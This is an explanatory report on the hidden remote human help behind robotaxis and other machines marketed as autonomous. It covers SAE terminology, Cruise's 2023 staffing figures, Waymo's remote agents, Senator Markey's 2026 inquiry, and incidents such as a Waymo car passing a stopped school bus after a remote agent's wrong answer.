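# Hidden teleoperation and remote human help behind machines sold as autonomous

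## When is a machine autonomous if people help it from a distance?

Several robotaxis, checkout-free shops and humanoid robots sold as working on their own have relied on people the customer does not see, such as staff who advise a stuck car, reviewers who check shop video, or operators who use a headset to move a robot's arms. The share of the work these people do varies by product, and companies often dispute outsiders' accounts of it. They disagree partly because people use "autonomous" to mean several different things.

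Suppose a robotaxi, a taxi with nobody at the wheel, comes up behind a double-parked van and can get round it only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The car stops and signals an operations centre. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the industry's main vocabulary for automated driving, used this case in an interview, SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). In her account, a person at the centre then either drives the car round the van, using a joystick with a wireless link to the steering and brakes, or sends an instruction and leaves the steering and braking to the car's software. People may also be involved without directing the car. An employee may watch its cameras the whole time without intervening, or somebody may review the recording the next morning to see whether the stop was necessary. A passenger would notice little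 difference between these four kinds of involvement.

### Steering, answering, watching, reviewing

Wendling's committee wrote the vocabulary in SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard from an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. Its definitions rest on the "dynamic driving task", which covers everything a driver does from moment to moment, including steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, reacting to what is there and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Remote driving is the "real-time performance of part or all" of that task by someone who is not at the car's own controls, whether miles away or in the back seat. Remote assistance happens only when a driverless car meets a situation it cannot manage and a person elsewhere supplies "information or advice" so that the trip can go on. The software performs the whole driving task throughout. In one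 of the standard's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed.

SAE International avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, trace the confusion to at least 1989, when the researcher Thomas Sheridan noted that the word usually meant direct and continuous human control but could also cover robots that a person only supervised. The robotaxi firm Zoox also used the term broadly, applying "teleoperators" to staff who suggest paths and label objects on a touchscreen, which SAE calls assistance. The word is more useful in its narrow sense, where a person directly controls a machine's movements from a distance with a steering wheel,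 a joystick or a motion-tracking headset. That sense matches SAE's remote driving and also fits robots without wheels. "Operator" can then be the general word for anyone who teleoperates, assists or watches over machines from afar.

Driving and assisting are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. Recognising objects is part of the driving task, and the software is supposed to perform all of that task, so a person who identifies the bag seems to be doing a small part of the driving. Bogdoll and colleagues noted this problem but did not resolve it. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, propose deciding by where the person's input enters the car's software. Driving software senses, then plans, then acts. Under their proposal, the person is assisting if the software uses the input while sensing or planning, and driving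 if the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators that move the car.

By this criterion, a car can be autonomous even if a remote worker uses a steering wheel to help it. Shi and colleagues imagine a car that has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. A remote worker turns a steering wheel to show that a driver would go around it, or keeps the wheel straight to show that a driver would go over it. The car uses this as information about the shadow and does its own steering. The criterion is good for engineers but hard for anyone else to apply, because a photograph of a room full of steering wheels can't show whether the workers' signals steer the cars or only inform them.

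Monitoring means watching live data from a machine, and specialists disagree about whether it is a separate kind of help. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) lists it as a third category, with very limited means of intervening. Shi and colleagues treat it as part of driving and assisting, arguing that nobody can watch effectively without knowing what they are watching for. The British standards body BSI (2023) goes further and says that a person beyond line of sight who watches the road, ready to intervene immediately if safety requires it, is already a remote driver.

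J3016 distinguishes monitoring from being receptive. A person can hear a fire alarm without monitoring it. Similarly, a remote assistant who waits for requests only needs to be receptive and can attend to another car in the meantime, while someone who must watch one car continuously cannot. Two control rooms with the same screens can therefore need very different numbers of people.

In after-the-fact review, a person checks or corrects a system's output once the event is over. J3016 has no role for this person. Its five kinds of human user are the driver, the passenger, the person ready to take over, the dispatcher and the remote assistant. The omission is reasonable for cars, because a later review can't change how the car was driven. Review can matter more in a shop that bills people from video. If a reviewer corrects the receipt before it reaches the shopper, the review is part of the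 service, even though nobody controlled anything live. If the reviewer only labels old footage to train the software, the shop could keep running without that person.

### Movement, safety and disclosure

Public arguments about autonomy treat three questions as one: who controls the machine's movement, whether it could continue or at least stop safely without help, and whether the company told its customers about the people helping remotely. Each question needs different evidence, and a product can do well on one and badly on another.

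SAE International states that "Remote driving is not driving automation." The law has begun to make the same distinction. California's Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026 and which takes effect in July 2028, separates people who can drive a car remotely from people who only send it guidance or commands. It requires the remote drivers to be in the United States and hold an American licence, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026).

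The SAE levels, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), are of limited help here. At Level 3 the software drives, but a person must stand ready to take over. At Level 4 the software must be able to bring the car to a safe stop by itself, though only within set conditions such as a mapped district. Sources disagree about what happens to the level when a person drives the car remotely. Wendling classed a car that depends on remote driving to pass an obstacle such as a van as Level 3, and one that needs only instructions as Level 4. Bogdoll and colleagues put the car at Level 1 or 2 for as long as the remote driving lasts. J3016, the SAE standard that defines the levels, describes a Level 4 campus delivery vehicle that breaks down, parks at the roadside, and returns to its yard under a remote driver's control with no change of level. The standard also treats the level as a statement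 of what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, not as something measured. A "Level 4" label in a press release is therefore weak evidence about who was steering at a given time.

Stopping safely and continuing a trip are separate abilities, and the second question has to be asked about each. SAE International uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot go on. The car may stop on the hard shoulder or in the lane it was already in. The robotaxi behind the van can stop without help but needs help to continue. Much of the dispute over robotaxis is about this difference. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, came out of an inquiry into seven American companies that began in February 2026. In it, the companies maintain that their cars can drive safely without remote staff, and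 several add that a car that loses its connection will often pull over. The senator's office takes that design as a sign that the cars rely on the staff. Both have a point, the companies about stopping and the senator about continuing. A stop that protects the passenger can still be a nuisance to everyone else, which is why the California law also provides for fines when a robotaxi obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes.

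Assistance can also weaken the safety that the software provides. Shi and colleagues consider a car that halts because its software has detected an object, and an assistant who then tells it the area is drivable. The car may now ignore the object. It may also be outside the conditions it was designed for, where it cannot reliably avoid a collision. They hold that the assistant must then watch continuously. On that stretch of road, the car depends on a person for much of its safety even though the software controls its movement.

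The words used to describe a vehicle can hide its dependence on remote help. J3016 advises against the word "autonomous", partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside parties for important functions. The standard calls a system that does so "cooperative". "Unmanned" has a similar fault, because a car with nobody in it may have a remote driver. Disclosure also varies in how many customers it reaches. Markey's office called remote help largely unknown to the public before its inquiry, while Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) cites a detailed description of the company's assistance service from 2024. Both can be true, since few passengers may have read that description. A notice in the app at the time of booking would be much better evidence that customers knew.

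A machine can pass one of these tests and fail another. Staff at the German company Vay drive its vehicles remotely, so it fails on control, but it discloses this openly by calling the practice "teledriving". A Level 3 car whose standby driver sits in an office does better on control, since software drives most of the time, but it cannot guarantee a safe stop in every case without that driver. A robotaxi that steers itself, can always stop safely, and gets frequent advice from staff its owner never mentions would pass on control and stopping but fail on disclosure. It would be wrong to call that robotaxi "fake", though its customers could fairly complain that they weren't told about the staff.

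### Counting the people

There are at least three ways to count the people a fleet needs. Operators on duty are those working at a given moment. Operators employed are all those on the payroll, including those off duty. Total support staff are everyone who keeps the fleet running: operators, field crews, mechanics, cleaners and customer support. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international counterpart of J3016, gives an idea of how much work this last group does. Its list of fleet functions includes readiness checks, dispatch, emergencies, customer requests, dealings with the police, and repairs.

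A hypothetical fleet of 120 cars runs day and night, with four operators on duty at all times. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. An employee on a 40-hour contract might average 34 hours a week at the desk after holidays, sickness and training. Each desk then needs about five people, so the company employs 20 operators. Another 40 people clean, charge, repair and recover the cars and answer customers, which brings the total to 60.

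| Headcount | People | Cars in service per person |
|---|---|---|
| Operators on duty | 4 | 30 |
| Operators employed | 20 | 6 |
| Total support staff | 60 | 2 |

All three ratios describe the same operation on the same day, but a company that wants to look highly automated has reason to quote thirty and a critic to quote two.

The ratio also depends on which cars are counted. If the company owns 150 cars and keeps 30 in the workshop, dividing 150 by four gives 37.5 cars per operator, even though the four operators are looking after only 120. If only 40 cars are out at four in the morning and all four operators are still on duty, the ratio drops to ten. "Machines per operator" should therefore always mean machines in service divided by operators on duty at the same moment. Even then, it does not measure how much help the machines get. Four operators looking after 120 cars have a ratio of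 30 whether they answer requests all night or get hardly any.

### One hidden person per machine

Hidden human help is older than software. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen, an official at the Habsburg court in Vienna, presented a chess-playing machine that came to be called the Turk. It was a life-sized figure in Ottoman dress, seated behind a cabinet. Before a game, he opened the cabinet's doors one after another to show the clockwork, while a chess player inside slid on a movable seat to stay out of view. Magnets in the pieces moved small markers on the underside of the board, so the player could follow the game, and levers worked the figure's arm. Exhibitors toured with the Turk into the nineteenth century. The player sat inches from the board, so this was not remote control, but the Turk still fails on every count because a person chose and made each move, the machine could not play without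 one, and audiences paid to see a machine that supposedly played by itself.

The "Wizard of Oz" research method uses a similar trick. The psychologist John F. Kelley named it around 1980 at Johns Hopkins University, where he was developing a calendar program that would understand ordinary typed English. Participants typed requests to what seemed to be a working program, but at first Kelley was interpreting them himself, out of sight. He built the software from the phrases people used, then ran more sessions in which he stepped in only when it failed, and less and less as it improved. The method lets designers find out how people will use a program before anyone has written it, and researchers ordinarily tell participants about the hidden person afterwards. A company that uses staff to cover for immature software is doing something similar, but with paying customers, and nobody is obliged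 to tell them afterwards about the hidden staff.

The Turk and Kelley's early sessions saved no labour, since each machine took at least one skilled person. A machine that needs only a thirtieth of an operator does save labour, and for governments that has political consequences. Governments have so far depended on police, soldiers and security officers to carry out coercion, and these enforcers can refuse. If machines took over some of that work, the people who assist, watch and repair them could refuse too, so it matters how many of them there are and which ones are counted. In the invented fleet, four people could refuse during tonight's shift. The other 56 could not stop the machines as quickly, but without mechanics and field crews the fleet would shrink as cars broke down.

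## What did Cruise disclose about its remote staff in 2023?

Few robotaxi companies publish enough for an outsider to calculate even one of these ratios. Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors controlled, did so under pressure in November 2023. Over a few days, a newspaper, Cruise's chief executive and a Cruise spokesperson released a total of half a dozen figures, and readers drew opposite conclusions about whether the cars drove themselves.

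Cruise's remote staff were already publicly known by then. In September 2022, Reuters asked the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, whether he could see Cruise ever removing remote human oversight from its fleet. He replied "Why?", according to Scott (2022) in *Self-Driving Cars May Always Need Human Attention, Cruise CEO Says*. He thought passengers would like knowing that somebody was there to help. According to Broersma, in *Self-Driving Cars ‘May Require Human Element In Long Term’*, Cruise had not previously acknowledged that it might need such people for the long term. It still had not said how often the cars used them.

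### From the collision to the figures

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later published engineering findings that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and so pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

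The remote assistants in Scottsdale, Arizona, could do little because the car had already begun to pull over by the time a three-second clip reached their screens, according to Mathews (2024) in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup*. The Autopian, a car news site, quoted notes from Cruise's interviews in which one assistant described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and another described seeing the car already moving to the side. Cruise had laid off the two assistants it interviewed by the time its outside law firm wanted to question them, so nobody has established exactly what the assistants saw.

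The next day, a Cruise manager did mention remote assistance to a state regulator, saying that the car had stopped immediately and contacted it. He left out the dragging, according to the sworn *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (Kong, 2023). The California Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise failed to disclose the pull-over at another meeting that day, and cited this when it suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then took its cars off the road nationwide.

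*Robotaxi Economics* (2023), a blog post hostile to the business, quotes the controversial passage from a New York Times report on Cruise published on 3 November. The Times reported that Cruise had 400 cars, half of them in San Francisco, and "a vast operations staff" of 1.5 workers per vehicle. Two people familiar with the operation told the newspaper that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Readers could easily conclude that Cruise had replaced each driver with 1.5 remote drivers.

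Vogt responded that Sunday on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He wrote that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban areas, and that the Times's mileage figure measured how often a car opened a session, not how often a person did anything. The next day a spokesperson gave CNBC more detail, which Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reproduces. The spokesperson said that a session began every four to five miles, that staff answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds, and that there was roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars during driverless operations.

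### What each number counts

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 workers per vehicle | The Times | Operations staff, whose jobs the Times did not break down |
| Every 2.5–5 miles | The Times | Interventions by workers, or, on Vogt's account, sessions that cars opened |
| Every 4–5 miles | Cruise's spokesperson | Sessions that cars opened |
| 2–4% of driverless time | Vogt and the spokesperson | Time with a session open |
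| One per 15–20 vehicles | Cruise's spokesperson | Remote assistants during driverless operations |
| 98% within 3 seconds | Cruise's spokesperson | How soon staff answered, not how long a session lasted |

Cars could have had a session every few miles and still spent only 2–4% of their time in sessions if each one was short. Cruise gave no speed, but at a guessed city average of 10 miles an hour, including time at traffic lights, a car would take 24 to 30 minutes to drive four to five miles. At 2–4% of that time, a session would average between about 30 and 70 seconds. If the Times's lowest figure of 2.5 miles were right, a car would open a session every 15 minutes, and the average session would last 18 to 36 seconds. Either result fits Vogt's description, in which many sessions were requests to confirm that the car could proceed and took seconds, while a few took longer because the assistant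 had to guide the car through something difficult.

Vogt also explained that many sessions ended before the assistant had looked at the problem, because cars often asked for help before they were certain to need it and then resolved the problem themselves. The spokesperson gave blocked routes and hard-to-identify objects as typical reasons for an early request. The Times's word "intervened" was therefore probably too strong for a good part of the total, but Vogt gave no number beyond "many", so the exact share is unknown.

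The gap between 1.5 workers per car and one assistant per 15 to 20 cars looks worse, since the second figure is only 0.05 to 0.07 assistants per car. Shifts explain part of the gap. Mathews reports that Cruise's assistants worked four ten-hour days a week, so staffing one desk around the clock would take about five employees. That works out to 0.25 to 0.33 assistants on the payroll for each car. If the 1.5 was also a payroll count, more than one worker per car was doing some other job. Vogt believed that the Times had included people who clean, charge and maintain the cars. The Scottsdale centre also housed customer service, an incident team and roadside dispatch.

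### How busy were the assistants?

If a car needs an assistant 4% of the time, one assistant can in principle look after 25 cars. At 2%, the limit is 50. Both limits assume that no two cars need help at once and that the assistant never takes a break. Cruise ran 15 to 20 cars per assistant, well below both limits.

An assistant with 15 cars that each needed help 2% of the time would have had a session open for 30% of the shift, or 80% with 20 cars at 4%. At the assumed 10 miles an hour, a new session would have arrived every 72 to 120 seconds. The real workload was probably not near 80% for long, because staff can answer 98% of calls within three seconds only if somebody is nearly always free. Sessions that the cars resolved themselves would have lightened it further. But the assistants also did work that the published ratio leaves out. They monitored cars that had human drivers, and told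 a supervisor if a driver let go of the wheel or blinked too slowly.

Vogt said Cruise had deliberately overstaffed its small fleet to handle local bursts of requests, and that he expected a larger fleet to need fewer assistants per car. That is plausible if cars get stuck independently, because a busy spell in one district will usually coincide with a quiet one elsewhere. But a larger fleet doesn't reduce the number of assistants needed per car when a single cause stops many cars at once, as a software fault did to Cruise's fleet in San Francisco in 2022.

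### Weak autonomy or cheap insurance?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic of driverless cars, responded to the Times report within a day in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, which compared the company to the blood-testing firm whose technology did not do what its founder claimed. He read the 1.5 workers as "external operators", which Vogt's reply and the ratio given to CNBC both contradict. He fairly cautioned that nobody yet knew what the numbers referred to, and that the interventions might be for minor things. He also quoted the safety expert Missy Cummings, who told him that remote operators could well be "the dark secret of ALL self-driving", and reported the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the word "autonomous" barely applied.

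Press accounts were also inconsistent. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reported that the remote centre was helping "pretty much all the time", but also gave the 2–4% figure. Teague's *Shocker* found it unsurprising that cars still in testing occasionally needed human help, but reported Vogt's range as "roughly four percent".

Vogt argued that 2–4% was already so low that cutting it further would save little, and the arithmetic supports him. At $18 an hour, the *Robotaxi Economics* estimate of an Uber driver's net earnings, a remote assistant covering 15 to 20 cars would cost between 90 cents and $1.20 per car per hour. The average San Francisco ride brought in $10.50. Even if Cruise paid its assistants twice that hourly wage, abolishing them would hardly have changed its finances. *Robotaxi Economics* concluded that the "remote drivers" would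 cost more than the drivers they replaced, at $306 a day against $144 for an Uber driver. Its figure included about $90 a day for the car and priced all 1.5 workers per car at $18 an hour, though most of those workers were probably not remote assistants.

The other workers are a more serious problem for the business. If the Times's figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle is accurate, Marcus was right that Cruise had more support staff than vehicles. How that compares with an ordinary taxi depends on whether the figure counts everyone on the payroll or only the people on duty at a given moment. A taxi on the road day and night needs four or five drivers on the payroll, so 1.5 employees per car would be an improvement, at least for cars with enough passengers to run at all hours. If 1.5 people were on duty for each car, Cruise was using more labour than a taxi firm would.

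Remote help could be cheap and still be necessary, and Vogt's percentages are little evidence either way. A car that gets 30 seconds of advice every 25 minutes might have managed without it, or might have been stuck in the road until somebody came to fetch it. In a second post, *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, Marcus argued that Cruise's approach should be called "remotely-assisted driving", a kind of semi-autonomy, and that no company had published clean data on how its cars performed without such help. He was right about the data, but he went too far in inferring from one company's request rate that true self-driving was a long way off, because the rate depends on how cautious the software is as well as how capable.

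Brad Templeton, who writes about robotaxis, argued in *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* (2023) that requests a few times an hour had nothing to do with safety and did not hurt the commercial case. The engineer Philip Koopman partly agrees. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), he thinks the disclosure should never have been a scandal, since other companies also rely on remote staff and have good reason to. But he warns that pressure to reduce requests can make cars less safe, because a car that fails to request help may do something dangerous. His example is the collision of 2 October, in which the car did not wait for remote help before it began to drag the pedestrian. On that view, a remote session every four or five miles is poor evidence that a car drives badly, and a company that boasts of fewer sessions might deserve more suspicion.

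Cruise's spokesperson said that an assistant supplied "wayfinding intel" and did not control the car, which would make the work remote assistance in SAE's terms. Koopman rejects the industry's vocabulary and would count any remote help that involves the vehicle's motion as driving, because a wrong answer from the assistant can cause a crash.

### What Cruise never disclosed

Cruise never broke down the 1.5 workers per car by job or said whether the figure was right. Vogt wrote only that he believed it included other functions. It is also unclear whether the Times's sources counted workers on the payroll or on duty, and which cars they included. The ratio implies 600 workers for the whole fleet of 400 cars, or 300 for the 200 cars in San Francisco. The size of the fleet is also uncertain. In November 2023, Cruise filed a recall with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, that covered 950 units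 of driverless software. That count came from two years of software release records, so it does not necessarily mean that 950 cars were in service.

Cruise also did not publish the number of assistants, the spread of session lengths, or the share of sessions in which a car would have stayed stuck without an assistant's answer. The last figure would have helped most to settle the argument with Marcus. Gizmodo asked what kinds of control the assistants had, how Cruise secured the connection and how big the team was, but its article includes no reply. One former assistant told Mathews about trying to move a car while a man sat on its bonnet. This shows that staff could get a stationary car moving, but not whether they steered it or proposed a path. Every figure in the dispute came from Cruise or anonymous insiders, and no outside body checked them.

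With the fleet parked, the assistants spent their shifts labelling thousands of video clips. Vogt resigned, and General Motors cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion and dismissed about 900 people, 24% of its employees. The law firm Cruise hired blamed the suspension on poor leadership and on the company's dealings with regulators. Mathews (2024) later reported that Cruise returned to the road in 2024 with human drivers aboard but still lost $435 million in the third quarter of that year, and that General Motors was considering outside investment. In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

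## How much human help do robotaxis use in 2026?

In early 2026, a senator asked seven American companies how often their vehicles get human help, and none would tell him. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, did disclose how many assistants it has on duty. Its figures imply that assistants spend an average of at most about 1.75 minutes per trip, and probably much less. Tesla has given no comparable number, but its operators sometimes drive the cars themselves.

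Most of the evidence comes from Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, and his office later published the replies in one file. The first reply is from Aurora, a driverless truck company. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes an arrangement, shared by most of the seven companies, in which the software acts on a remote assistant's advice only if it can find a safe way to do so.

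### How a Waymo car asks for advice

A Waymo car contacts a human, whom the company calls a Remote Assistance agent, when it encounters an ambiguous situation. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, it may do this even when it could confidently continue without help. The request goes to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of request. Some requests are simple checks of whether anyone is still in the car or whether the seats are clean, while others are for a path around an obstacle. The agent looks at live pictures from the car, sends an answer, and returns to a common pool to wait for the next car. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission both ways and the agent's thinking time.

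A robotaxi's software often resolves a request for help before the remote agent does. Waymo claims that this happens with the vast majority of requests. Cruise's chief executive had said the same of "many" requests from his company's cars.

When an answer arrives in time, the car can still reject it or delay acting on it. In a video Waymo published in 2024, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to ride into that path. Once the road is clear, the car reverses to make room, the agent proposes rejoining the road, and the car does so.

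A more senior group, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing. Its members have the only Waymo tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the hard shoulder of a fast road, a team member can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of traffic. Waymo told Markey that nobody had ever used the tool outside training.

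Outsiders can't easily check that. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme in 2025, visiting one of its centres for several days and examining whether the agents were assisting the cars or driving them. Waymo reports that its practices conformed to the industry's guidelines, but the public is relying on Waymo's description of the result. Cruise never offered evidence of this kind.

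### What 70 agents can do

On 17 February 2026, Waymo said that about 70 remote agents, including its Event Response Team, were on duty worldwide at any given time. Each week, its fleet of 3,000 cars provided over 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles. Waymo had previously kept such staffing numbers confidential, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*.

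Dividing 3,000 by 70 gives 43 cars per agent, a ratio that Waymo does not state. This probably overstates how many cars each agent handles, because 3,000 is the whole fleet, including any cars that are charging or in the workshop. Waymo has not said how many cars are in service at a given moment, but its mileage allows a rough estimate. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles in an average hour. If cars on the road average 15 mph, including stops, about 1,590 are driving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. An average of 10 mph would give 34 per agent, but four-fifths of the fleet would have to be driving around the clock, which seems unlikely given the time cars need for charging. Including cars parked between bookings would raise the ratio somewhat, though they seldom need advice.

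One person could not steer even 23 cars at once. *The AV Market Strategist*, a newsletter whose commentary Human Progress reprinted, rightly argued that anyone who still called these "remote-controlled cars" would now have to account for hard data.

The same figures give an upper limit on the average help per trip. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. That is 106 seconds for each of 400,000 trips, or just under 11 seconds for each of four million miles. Agents could average that much only if they were always busy, and then they could not answer new requests within seconds. They also spend part of their shifts dealing with collisions and dirty seats. The average trip must therefore take much less than 106 seconds of their time, though a badly stuck car may need several minutes.

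It is harder to say whether Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did. Waymo's ceiling of 11 seconds of help per mile is a little over 4% of driving time at 15 mph, while Cruise reported an average of 2–4% in 2023. Waymo's actual use may well be much lower than its ceiling, and Waymo claims in its letter that requests per mile have fallen materially over the years. But its staffing figures are also consistent with its cars requesting help about as often as Cruise's did.

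About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. With 70 agents on duty at a time, about 35 are in the Philippines, a group Futurism called an "army". Staffing one desk day and night takes about five employees, so Waymo would employ about 350 agents in all, or one for every eight or nine cars.

The distance to Waymo's overseas centres matters less than its critics suppose. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. Markey's office calls the difference significant. It is proportionally large, but an extra tenth of a second each way adds little to the several seconds an agent takes to read a scene and choose an answer. Other companies reported similar delays to Markey's staff: 100–140 milliseconds for May Mobility, 200 for Nuro, and 300 for pictures travelling from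 a Motional car to its assistant. Aurora and Tesla gave no figure. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but concedes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

Any ratio of Waymo cars to remote agents for late 2026 would be a guess, because the latest public count of agents dates from February and the fleet has grown by half since then. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the fleet at 4,488 vehicles when the company recalled all of them in November. Dividing that by the February staff would give 64 cars per agent, but Waymo had told Markey that it would adjust staffing as its request rate changed, and it would need about 105 agents just to keep the February ratio. The agents' work has also changed, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over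 closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo had stopped using American freeways after California barred its cars from them for entering active construction zones.

### What the companies would not tell the senator

Markey asked the seven companies how often remote assistants took part, per mile or per trip, and in what share of those sessions a person's input changed the car's plan. All seven withheld both figures. The share would be more useful because it would leave out the many requests that don't change the plan.

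The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles request human help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress and expansion plans. It also argued that the raw number of requests was not material to how well the software performed. May Mobility said that its rate kept changing and that publishing it without a standard definition could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial confidentiality. Tesla skipped the question and said at the end of its letter that some answers would reveal trade secrets. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies".

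Motional, which runs its remote assistance from Las Vegas, came closest to answering this question. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved getting around unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026, after its software had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, the share was about 6%. The drop is a sign of progress on that kind of problem, but it does not show whether the total number of interactions fell, because the share could also shrink if other kinds of requests grew.

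May Mobility's worry about misleading figures is reasonable, because many readers mistook Cruise's sessions for interventions. The trade-secret argument is weaker. A competitor could learn something from a detailed breakdown by city and type of request, but it is hard to see what it would gain from one national average. Waymo was also inconsistent about secrecy. In its letter, it lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among the things it can't disclose, but it gives the number of agents and the size of the fleet a few pages earlier.

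Missy Cummings, the engineering professor who called remote operators the industry's dark secret in 2023, has a blunter explanation. She told Wired, in remarks that Futurism reported, that companies hide the rate because it would make clear "how not-capable these systems really are". She may be right about some companies. But after what happened to Cruise, a company with a good rate would also have a reason to keep quiet, so we can't tell from silence alone which companies have bad numbers.

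Counts of human interventions are hard to interpret without knowing what each count includes. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), an anonymous former Waymo operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to "disengage" the software and intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The letter says the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. The operator and the company may have been counting different events as disengagements.

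Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, would rather ask whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe as a pair. He suspects that companies put off the question of who is accountable for the assistants because they keep expecting them to become unnecessary soon. To judge the pair's safety, a regulator would need to know how often the cars request help, how often assistants give wrong answers, and what the cars do after a wrong answer.

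Federal rules may require some of this. Markey asked the road safety agency NHTSA to investigate when he published his findings on 31 March. A statement from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a bill that would set standards for assistants' location, qualifications and delays and require companies to report. The concern is bipartisan. Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, had already asked the Transportation Department to look into Waymo's staff in the Philippines, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

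### A wrong answer about a school bus

The best-documented mistake by a remote assistant happened in Austin, Texas, shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so.

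Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hit.

Markey's office asked whether the agent in this case held an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Both explanations are unlikely because the agent was in Michigan. Waymo requires its agents to be licensed drivers, and the ones without American licences work overseas. The connection from Michigan is among the faster ones, and even a picture half a second old would have shown the bus with its signals on. The agent seems to have made a mistake, perhaps because other drivers were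 passing the bus, but investigators have not yet given a cause.

Markey's office also asked why the car obeyed. The car had been right to stop, and the human answer made it less safe, even though all seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is believable when an assistant proposes a path, because the car can check the path against its own sensors, as the car in Waymo's video did with the cyclist. A car can check much less when it asks what something is. This car asked because it was unsure whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for overruling the reply.

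Assistants did not cause every such incident. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that in December Waymo had blamed a software issue for cars that slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on. That month the company also notified NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, since most of the violations came after Waymo considered the problem fixed. It is not known how many of the violations involved an assistant's answer.

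### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla lets remote operators drive its robotaxis. Markey had asked all seven companies whether they ever allowed this, and only Tesla, which replied in late March, said it did. An operator in Austin or Palo Alto may take over a car that is stationary or nearly so and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla described this as a rare last resort that avoids waiting for a field worker or the emergency services to move a stranded car. Operators can also nudge a car a short way forward or back, restart its systems and change its destination.

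SAE International calls this remote driving, so the car is not driving itself at those moments. The delay also matters more than it does for Waymo's agents. At 10 mph a car travels over four feet in 300 milliseconds, and Tesla has not published its delay.

Tesla has reported three crashes with a remote operator in control. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* takes the details from the company's filings with the safety agency:

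| Date | Place | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | The car would not move forward. The operator turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation. The operator hit a construction barricade. | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | The operator was getting the car out of a dead-end road and hit a hidden tree stump on a grassy slope. | 2 mph |

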